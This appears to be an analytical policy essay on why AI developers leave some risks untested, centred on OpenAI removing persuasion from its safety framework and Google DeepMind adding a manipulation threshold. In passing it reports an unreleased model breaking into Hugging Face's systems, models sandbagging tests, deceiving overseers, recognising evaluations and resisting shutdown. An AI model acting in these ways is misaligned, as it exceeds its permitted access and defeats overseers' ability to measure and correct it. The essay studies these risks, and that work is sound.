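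Companies can plan a response to a risk before anyone has proved that the risk is real. Karnofsky had no prior proof that models were dangerous persuaders when he sketched a threshold for persuasion, in the same paper as his biological ones. Experts in persuasion would try to use a model to change votes at a lower cost per vote than any known method. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to the AI method or a traditional one and compare their opinions afterwards. If the model proved dramatically more cost-effective, the developer could review its abilities and likely effects more closely, and restrict it if necessary. Karnofsky also remarked that companies don't wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before they build larger models, so they shouldn't wait for one before they plan safeguards.

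The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five when read as a general rule. It describes a habit that developers have already broken in one domain and could break in others.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Casper and colleagues collect statements from this and similar debates. Newsom wanted the state's approach to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep the existing rules until they understood the marginal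 risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took the milder position that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal policy".

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Researchers study what they can measure, companies disclose what suits them, and the industry funds or employs many of the researchers. A government that acts only on this evidence will systematically neglect certain problems, and waiting for more evidence may make it harder to gather.

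Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce information. They list fifteen process rules for AI, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders and prompt reporting of incidents.

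Developers might object that fifteen rules are a heavy burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do what the most demanding ones require. To the worry that the information will lead to stricter laws later, they reply that it would do so only by persuading lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article also called for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though it gave regulators no particular role in them. In June 2025 a working group that Newsom had asked for advice published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), with Bommasani as one of two lead writers. The report counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, and it recommends "evidence-generating policy".

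The neglect loop depends on when a lawmaker demands evidence of danger. Demanding it before requiring an expensive safeguard is reasonable, and developers' own thresholds work the same way. But a lawmaker who demands it before requiring a test is asking for evidence that the test is meant to provide.

Two parts of Casper and colleagues' case fit the loop less well. First, they compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. Those industries cast doubt on evidence scientists had already produced, whereas a neglected domain has little evidence to doubt. Second, their fifteen rules are "risk-agnostic", meaning that none addresses a particular kind of harm. A developer could register its model, assess the risks it chose, publish its plans and still leave manipulation out. Process rules would help most with neglected domains if an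 outsider could also choose what to test.

### Good reasons to leave a domain alone

Even if all five premises hold for a domain, a developer may be right not to test it, because the harm may be too small to justify the experts' time. Karnofsky's damage cut-off excludes such domains. An analysis of how the harm would happen and what would limit it is a good basis for judging the harm small, but a lack of reported cases is a poor one if nobody has looked.

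Someone other than the developer may also have a better remedy. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very useful to fraudsters. After the first incidents, banks would probably invest more in detecting fraud, perhaps with equally capable AI, and the damage might never become catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues describe similar measures for society at large, such as stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content. If these measures would be the same whatever a developer's test found, the test adds little. But while banks learn about fraud from their own losses, few institutions keep similar records of people manipulated by chatbots, so whoever is responsible for the remedy may need the test result to know how urgent the problem is.

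A further defence is that a bad test can be worse than none, because a clean result may falsely reassure people. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, since testers with little access or time often miss faults and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. A result can also go out of date because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes, a system may gain new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can repeat the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from the result to the claim. It considers behavioural tests often adequate for narrow questions of moderate consequence, such as demographic bias, but inadequate for proving that a model has no hidden objectives.

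Manipulation tests may be especially prone to false reassurance. A low score on basic biology questions is reassuring because the real task is harder. But a ten-minute conversation with a volunteer is not an easier version of a year-long relationship with a lonely user, and a model might do badly at the first and well at the second. A clean result from a short experiment therefore deserves distrust, though an alarming one would still be worth knowing.

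### Four patterns that resemble the loop

Other patterns can also leave a domain without tests or a response, and each needs a different remedy. One way to identify them is to imagine giving the developer a ready-made response plan, and then an alarming test result instead. Either would be enough to break the neglect loop.

| Pattern | If the developer receives a response plan | If the developer receives an alarming result |
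|---|---|---|
| Neglect loop | It runs the test | It plans a response |
| Testing only what is easy to measure | It still has no good test | It plans a response |
| Commercial reluctance to look | It still avoids the test | It disputes the result or keeps quiet about it |
| Severity cut-off | It still skips the test, because it expects little harm | It acts only if the result shows harm above the cut-off |
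| Evidence dilemma | It tests, but models change faster than the evidence arrives | It acts, perhaps on a result that a newer model has overtaken |

Ease of measurement affects domains with and without response plans. In Casper and colleagues' example of social bias, researchers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group, and developers can train it to stop, but the same models still associate groups with different words and ideas in subtler ways. More realistic tests also cost more, as the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* points out, and a response plan does not make them cheaper.

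Companies also have legal reasons to be reluctant. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning companies about engineers who report possible design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer can use the emails to sway a judge or jury. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own written framework, so a company may prefer to promise less. More evidence won't overcome this kind of reluctance, because the company is trying to avoid that evidence.

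A severity cut-off is a deliberate choice about which harms deserve the most demanding safeguards. It can be sensible even if some serious harms fall below it. But it can also hide a neglect loop if a developer places a domain below the cut-off for lack of evidence of severe harm, when the developer has never tested for any.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is about when to act while evidence is accumulating, but in the neglect loop no evidence accumulates. A government that waits then runs the same risk of harm without learning anything more.

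### The trap conditions

Three conditions, here called the trap conditions, separate a domain caught in the neglect loop from one that people reasonably leave untested.

1. A test and a response would be worthwhile together.
2. Nobody has planned a response mainly because evidence is missing.
3. Nobody else is likely to supply that evidence in time.

The first condition excludes domains where the harm is small, another remedy would be better or every feasible test would mislead. The condition includes the word "together" because neither the test nor the response has to be worthwhile alone. Checking the condition requires a probability of danger that the missing test would help to estimate, but a rough figure is enough. In the earlier example, a perfect test followed by a safeguard was worthwhile at any probability of danger between about 0.7% and 90%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer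 scientists at Princeton, reject such estimates for the risks of artificial general intelligence because no past data exist to calibrate them. But a developer that declines to test is also relying on an estimate, since its choice makes sense only if the probability lies outside that range.

The second condition excludes commercial reluctance, well-founded severity cut-offs and domains where always-on safeguards are already enough. An outsider can look for signs that the condition holds in a developer's stated reasons for leaving a domain out and in its past reactions to bad news about other domains. The surest check is possible only once strong evidence arrives. If the developer still plans nothing, missing evidence was not the main obstacle.

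The third condition is about timing. Evidence arrives in time if the developer can still build a safeguard before many people are using a dangerous model. If the safeguard takes a year to build, a university study that appears six months after release is too late. Tests by rival developers also count, but a rival may be waiting for someone else to go first.

### Two equally risky domains

Suppose a developer faces two domains, A and B. Its next model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in each, and the possible harm and the cost of testing are the same for both. Three years ago, an employee who happened to know about A wrote a response plan for it, and the company developed a safeguard. Nobody did the same for B.

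The company tests A at every release. By the fourth release, it has a team for A, a record of scores and a threshold it has refined twice. For B, it has one sentence in its framework saying it has seen no evidence of significant risk. An auditor who read the files would probably think A was the greater danger, because every finding concerns A. If the employee had known about B instead, the auditor would probably have reached the opposite conclusion.

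In the earlier example, if the experts have time for only one domain, they should study B, even though the company already has a safeguard to use after a bad result in A. The company has already spent 30 developing that safeguard. It could now deploy it without any test, at a cost of 20, and avert an expected harm of 40, a gain of 20. A perfect test of A would raise the gain by 14, to 34, by avoiding needless deployments. Testing B, with a commitment to build a safeguard after a bad result, would raise the gain from 0 to 32.5.

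The answer changes if B's safeguard takes so long to develop that the company has to start work on it before the test. The gain from B is then only 4, and the experts should stay with A. A company that considers only domains with a written plan never makes this comparison, so it can't tell which case it is in.

B meets the first trap condition with either set of figures. Whether it meets the others depends on the people involved. The second condition holds if managers would draw up a plan for B as soon as they saw a bad result, because then missing evidence is the obstacle. If they have already rejected a plan because it would spoil a popular product, another test won't change their decision. The company can also leave B alone for now if a government institute tests every new model for it before release. But if the victims don't notice the harm, and outsiders can't study a model until after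 its release, B will probably stay untested while the models become more capable.

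## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its main framework

Unlike the company in the last example, which never wrote a plan for domain B, OpenAI wrote a plan for persuasion in December 2023 and tested its models against it for more than a year. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its main framework, along with the plan and the duty to test.

### A scale from low to critical

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four risk domains: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human direction. The persuasion domain included tests for deception and for social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, passwords or access).

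OpenAI worried that AI would make strong persuasion cheap. Such persuasion is rare because it takes a person a lot of work, such as a long face-to-face conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce any persuasion up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could produce cheaply.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
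|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, for example an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with an average person | Campaigners, marketers and scammers would in effect gain a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
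| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and the step from medium to high is very large. Medium is comparable to an average op-ed, and high to someone who can persuade a whole country. OpenAI did not explain how a test would detect that level of persuasiveness.

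The same rules applied to all four domains. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could keep developing one only if it scored high or lower. It illustrated the rules with two invented scenarios, the first about persuasion. In that scenario, a team finds that a newly trained model has reached high risk, and the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders accept the finding. The company then holds the model back until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and protects it against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. The team keeps testing the model with and without the safeguards, and an outside auditor checks the results if OpenAI can find a qualified one. The company releases the model only after these steps.

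So OpenAI had a planned response to persuasion, since it had committed to a delay, though the plan was thin. OpenAI mentioned general safeguards, such as refusals and limiting access to trusted users, but nothing specific that would make a very persuasive model less persuasive. It would have had to work that out after the bad result, while the model was on hold.

### From thousands of volunteers to two games

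OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The fullest persuasion tests are in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). For text, OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots made with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of the twelve comparisons, just enough to cross the threshold OpenAI had set in advance for rating text as medium risk.

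To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate seats, presumably so that the experiment could not tip a real election. Participants listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a person's. GPT-4o's clips shifted people's party preferences 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later the effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants recordings that argued the other side, to undo any influence. It rated the risk from voice low. GPT-4o also scored low in the other three domains, so the borderline result for text was the only reason its overall rating was medium.

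For its next models, OpenAI mostly stopped measuring people's opinions. The main persuasion test in the *o3-mini system card* uses posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI had models write replies, mixed these with persuasive replies by forum members, and collected 3,000 ratings from people who scored replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile, meaning a randomly chosen model reply had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI reserved "superhuman" for scores well above the 95th percentile. But the raters judged how persuasive a reply looked, and OpenAI didn't measure whether it changed their minds. In a second test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political posts. They chose posts by o1 over posts by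 GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, barely above chance.

The remaining two tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it sensibly. OpenAI ran a thousand conversations for each model. In MakeMeSay, the model being tested tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret code word, such as "crate", and loses if GPT-4o can guess the word afterwards.

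| Model | Persuasion rating | Tests with people | Tests against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text borderline medium, voice low | Opinion surveys, described above | None reported for this rating |
| o3-mini | Medium | 80th to 90th percentile on ChangeMyView | Without safeguards, got a payment in 79% of conversations and took 9% of the money |
| Deep research | Medium | 80th to 90th percentile on ChangeMyView | Got a payment in 36% of conversations, took 21% of the money, won 24% of code-word games |
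| GPT-4.5 | Medium | None reported for this rating | Got a payment in 57% of conversations, won 72% of code-word games |

Deep research is an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. It took the largest share of the money in the con-artist game but did worse than GPT-4o in the code-word game. GPT-4.5 got many payments by asking for only two or three dollars, so it collected less in total. If the tests closely tracked one underlying danger, they should not rank the models so differently. It is also hard to know whether a model that beats another AI model in these games could manipulate people.

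The persuasion tests therefore became cheaper and less realistic. OpenAI had surveyed thousands of volunteers for GPT-4o, but less than a year later it rated GPT-4.5 on two games between AI models. In both its *Deep research system card* and its *GPT-4.5 system card*, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach, because real persuasion also depends on how someone personalises the content, spreads it and presents it over time. The influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI had sketched a suitable test in a 2023 sample list, which included long-running conversations between a volunteer and a digital "friend", but the persuasion tests in these four cards include nothing like it.

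The same card for deep research shows how OpenAI treated other domains in which a model had scored medium. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats, and that it was putting more money into safeguards and harder tests. It promised to build a realistic practice network for cyberattacks. For persuasion, it argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass campaigns, so a propagandist would choose a cheaper model. That may be true of deep research, but it leaves open the risk from cheaper models and from a swindler who targets one rich victim.

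### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. All three safeguards are always in place.

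In the framework, OpenAI added that it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and how they affected users' emotional well-being. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Its examples were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets technical standards for showing where media came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such labels could help a reader who mistakes an AI-written post for a person's, but they would do little for a user who knows that an online friend is a chatbot and trusts it anyway.

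In its one-sentence formal explanation, OpenAI said that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which of its five conditions persuasion failed, and the answer is not obvious.

In 2023 OpenAI had described several plausible ways persuasion could cause harm. It counts a harm as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale or cost, and its 2023 risk scale for persuasion centred on near-zero cost. Persuasion was hard to measure, as OpenAI admits in the two system cards. Whether the harm is severe enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI already defined catastrophic risk in 2023 as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people. The money threshold stayed the same, but "many" became "thousands", and a manipulated election need not kill anyone.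 The last condition, that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, looks the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

None of this explains why OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category. These exploratory categories are for domains that fail the five conditions but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI included nuclear weapons, although it admits that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, and it could also have included a domain that is slow-acting or hard to measure. To leave persuasion off, OpenAI must have judged either that it could not plausibly contribute to severe harm or that other teams were handling it. The text gives some support to both readings but does not show which is correct.

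Parts of the old persuasion domain remain in the framework. Deception of overseers now falls under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and the definition of another, Long-range Autonomy, includes social engineering as something a model might do during a longer operation. OpenAI removed the part about a model's ability to change what ordinary people believe.

### Levels without consequences

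Two details of the new version bear on the neglect loop. The first is in the change log, where OpenAI explains that it removed the levels "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The old rules required action only when a model scored high.

OpenAI rated persuasion risk no higher than medium in the system cards for GPT-4o, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Under the old rules, it could not release a model whose risk stayed above medium with safeguards on, so none of the persuasion results it published with these models affected their release. Anyone applying the decision-relevance rule to that record would have given persuasion a low priority.

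Harmless scores would have been a poor reason to remove persuasion, because the next model might have scored high. The same reasoning would also have removed cyberattack. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates persuasion and weapons medium, but cyberattack and autonomy only low. OpenAI kept cyberattack, and sixteen months later it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in that category. The earlier harmless scores were a bad guide to later cyberattack risk, and such scores may be no better a guide for persuasion.

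The second detail is the table of Research Categories, which lists a "potential response" for every category. If a model can copy itself and survive on its own, OpenAI may move that ability to the main list. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI will find a way around this or assume the worst about the model's real ability. For nuclear threats, it will consult the government and strengthen safeguards. OpenAI also promises to develop threat models and tests for each category, publish summaries where it can, and send periodic reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the evidence calls for a change. Persuasion is not in the table, so it has no potential response and no such review.

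The table shows a response for every domain that OpenAI studies, and neither study nor response for persuasion, which it dropped. This pattern fits the neglect loop, but persuasion has no row because OpenAI excluded it, and the table doesn't show why. It does show that the other doubtful domains kept a regular route for new evidence to reach the people who can change the rules, and that persuasion lost it.

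### Reactions

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune* the day after the change, quotes experts who disagreed about it. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake to downgrade persuasion when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be existentially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious. He thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

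Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about a pattern in which companies lower the priority of a risk just as their models approach it. OpenAI's published scores only partly support this concern. Three models in a row scored in the same band on ChangeMyView, and o3-mini's political posts did worse than those of the latest GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 set records in the two games. The ChangeMyView test, which compares models with forum members, could not have shown whether models were approaching the high level, because nobody knows how a country-wide change agent would score on it.

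A safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously to *Fortune*, defended the removal. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous and ambivalent danger than a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion is ambivalent in that a model uses the same skill to talk someone out of a false belief as to talk them into it, whereas nobody has a legitimate need for help with a nerve agent. He is only partly right about the difficulty of evaluation, since OpenAI had managed a trial with 3,800 people, though such trials are slow and expensive.

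Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, disliked the new framework as a whole, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he wrote that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but much less about changes in people's views, which OpenAI had focused on. His objection to the definition is a good one, because the 2023 scale measured how much a model could change opinions, whether by honest or dishonest means. An excellent teacher would have scored high on it. A narrower domain built around manipulation would have answered his objection without leaving a gap in the framework.

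The fullest criticism of the removal is by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best things about the first version. He accepts that society should deal with persuasion at the medium level, but argues that it could not cope with a model at the critical level, which could convince almost anyone of almost anything.

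Mowshowitz's only explanation for the exclusion is the condition about instantaneous or irremediable harm. He sees the sense in that condition, since a company need not prepare years ahead for a harm that people can notice and muddle through. But a persuaded person does not want to be rescued, and a sufficiently skilled model could also convince people that it was not especially persuasive. The harm would then be irremediable in practice, even though each belief could in theory change back.

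The disagreement is about whether people can still recover after being persuaded. In OpenAI's own tests, the effect of a single clip or conversation had almost disappeared within a week, before OpenAI played the opposing arguments, so those arguments did not cause the recovery. The tests did not cover months of daily contact, the kind of exposure the influence operations pointed to. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for a level of persuasive skill that no model in these tests came near. It still matters, because the framework exists to prepare for abilities that models do not have yet. This means the case for restoring persuasion depends on forecasts, and OpenAI had stopped collecting the scores needed to make them.

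The timing condition can explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the main list, but not why it also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which are open to domains that fail that condition. Mowshowitz objected to the second omission, which is harder to defend than the first. Making persuasion a Research Category would have required a periodic review and some work on better tests, which OpenAI said it was already doing.

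### Harmful manipulation returns without a scale

The day after publishing version 2, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini. Its Safety Advisory Group rated both models in the three remaining domains, and OpenAI published no persuasion rating for either.

OpenAI returned to persuasion a year later, under the name harmful manipulation. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

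The severity bar is far lower here than in the main framework. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for instance, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The size of the harm is therefore a much weaker reason for leaving a domain without thresholds, although the "single incident" condition still fits an explosion better than a slow change in public opinion.

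OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the other three domains, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially, though it has not published one. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only in the other three domains. It says that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, and that many of the risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

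Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. It cannot take this precaution with manipulation, because the document has no threshold for it. OpenAI also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but nobody outside the company can tell what level of manipulation risk would be unacceptable.

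"Early stages" is an odd description, because OpenAI had published a four-level scale in 2023 and run a large trial in 2024. The charitable reading is that OpenAI had decided its old scale and tests were inadequate and was starting again. If so, it had been doing this for more than a year, since it wrote in the deep research and GPT-4.5 system cards that it was reconsidering its approach.

Monitoring after release has some advantages. An influence operation needs many accounts and many messages, which OpenAI can see on its own platform. OpenAI can also learn things from them that no laboratory test would show, as it did about repeated exposure. But monitoring shows the company only what people type, so it can't see what they come to believe. It also finds problems only after the model is in use.

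Deciding how closely to monitor a model also requires some idea of what it can do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, even though it ran extensive tests of cyberattack ability. For persuasion, OpenAI would be relying on monitoring with much less information about where to look.

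Later OpenAI documents report on related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reports that the company made the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with fraud. These results concern a model's default behaviour or whether it refuses harmful requests, whereas a persuasion test of the 2023 kind measures what the model could achieve if a determined user got past its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting, and the same caution applies here.

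The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 gave it a chance to reconsider removing persuasion. But Constantin attributes the rewrite to two events that both concern cyberattack, Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance document in May, it called the main framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so restoring persuasion there would matter most.

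### Whether persuasion is in the neglect loop

OpenAI had a planned response for persuasion and had tests, some of them good. It never gave the lack of a planned response as its reason for dropping persuasion. The simplest version of the critics' story, in which nobody tests because nobody plans, is therefore false for OpenAI. If the loop operates here at all, it has done so since April 2025, by making the removal hard to reverse. The trap conditions help to judge whether it does.

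The first condition, that a test and a response would be worthwhile together, probably holds, though the evidence is weaker than in biology. Safeguards appear to have some effect, since those on o3-mini reduced both the number of payments it extracted from GPT-4o and the total sum. Trials with volunteers are feasible. But nobody has shown how to make a model much less persuasive without making it worse at explaining and advising, and OpenAI may be right that society has better remedies for ordinary propaganda. At the high and critical levels, the stakes would justify a test even if the probability of danger were low.

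The second claim is that nobody has planned a response mainly because evidence is missing, and this is where the record supports the critics least. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The documents most directly support this explanation, which is a severity cut-off, with timing perhaps playing a part. Difficulty of measurement is the next best supported. OpenAI did not give it as a reason in 2025, but it had complained about its own tests weeks earlier, and in 2026 it described its approach to manipulation as undeveloped. Etzioni's suspicion about revenue could be right, because a high rating would have held up a release, but it is inferred from the company's interests and no published document confirms it.

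The cut-off could still hide a loop, in which poor testing leaves a risk without a planned response and the risk then goes untested because it has none. OpenAI judged that the harm fell below its cut-off after tests that, by its own account, missed what matters most in real persuasion. If better tests would have changed that judgement, missing evidence is part of the reason there is no plan. OpenAI says it revises its main list when it learns significant new information, so strong evidence might be enough to get persuasion put back. That won't be certain until such evidence arrives and the company responds to it.

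The third condition, that nobody else is likely to supply the evidence in time, holds for the period before release. Outside groups tested o3 and o4-mini during that period, but OpenAI's list of their studies includes none on persuasion. METR tested autonomy, two other groups tested deception and cyberattack, and the British and American government institutes tested cyberattack and biology, with the British also testing autonomy. After release anyone can run experiments on a model, and many researchers do, but by then it may have hundreds of millions of users. Another developer could supply the evidence by testing its own models and publishing the method. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

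## Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation, and other developers

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, the third company to do so according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. For sixteen months the framework had no threshold for persuasion or manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced one on 22 September 2025 and described it as putting into practice the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

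The press took more interest in another part of the update, the risk of models resisting shutdown. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) mentioned manipulation second, as a new category for "persuasiveness". In fact Google DeepMind had picked a narrower target than OpenAI's old persuasion domain, whose 2023 scale counted both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes the two. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

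### One threshold, marked exploratory

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds for severe harm. It sets them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that speed up or automate AI research.

A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the wording from September 2025.

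This definition covers only changes that come about through interaction with the model, which seems to leave out a propagandist who uses the model to write thousands of posts for other people to read. The harm must also be severe and additional to what would happen without generative AI. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or give a figure for severity, whereas OpenAI measures severity in deaths and dollars.

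Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory". It says research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that both the threshold and its way of assessing the risk may change substantially. Misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, also had this label in September 2025. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment into a regular domain and wrote rules for deciding when the risk is acceptable, but kept the exploratory label for manipulation.

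### What happens if a model reaches the threshold

Part of the planned response is protection against theft, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, which starts from the second level of a scale devised by the research institute RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a round-the-clock incident response team. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for manipulation, CBRN and cyberattack together, so manipulation, an exploratory domain, now has the same level as the two established misuse domains. The thresholds for AI research have levels 3 and 4.

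Google DeepMind sets only a moderate security level for manipulation because manipulation does its harm more slowly, society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, and stricter security would slow innovation. OpenAI's main framework also gives weight to how quickly harm occurs, which may help to explain why it has no manipulation domain. Google DeepMind's reasoning is easier to defend, because slow harm is a reason to spend less on security but not to stop measuring. But slowness helps only if somebody notices the harm while it is building up, and Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the social defences it relies on.

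The rest of the response is the same for every misuse domain. The company develops safeguards, tests them, and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve the release. The framework lists possible safeguards, including extra safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, identity checks, and payments to people who report flaws.

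None of these is specific to manipulation. Blocking instructions for making a nerve agent is a fairly clear task for a filter, but a manipulative conversation may contain no forbidden information, and the framework doesn't explain how a filter would recognise one. Google DeepMind says it may not decide on specific measures until a model reaches a threshold. It requires the release safeguards before a model is released outside the company, so a model over the manipulation threshold could stay in development and internal use without them.

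Google DeepMind can also consider what its competitors have released when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, releasing its own model adds little danger. That is sound as a calculation of marginal risk. But in a domain that other companies don't measure, nobody can say with confidence what a rival's model can do, and two companies could each justify a release by citing the other's model.

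The plan is thin, but it still commits the company to hold back a release until someone has argued that the model is safe enough. OpenAI's 2023 plan for persuasion did roughly as much.

### Models that reach no threshold

If a model falls below every threshold in an assessment, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable for further development and release. It reasons that such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

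This follows only if the thresholds cover all the important ways to do harm. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind could have built an extraordinarily manipulative model, and its ability to manipulate people would not have crossed any threshold in the framework. The same is true today of any domain that still has no threshold. A clean assessment therefore means that nobody found a danger in the domains the company assesses, but a reader can easily take it to mean more. Google DeepMind says that its other safety practices deal with other risks and that it keeps looking for domains to add.

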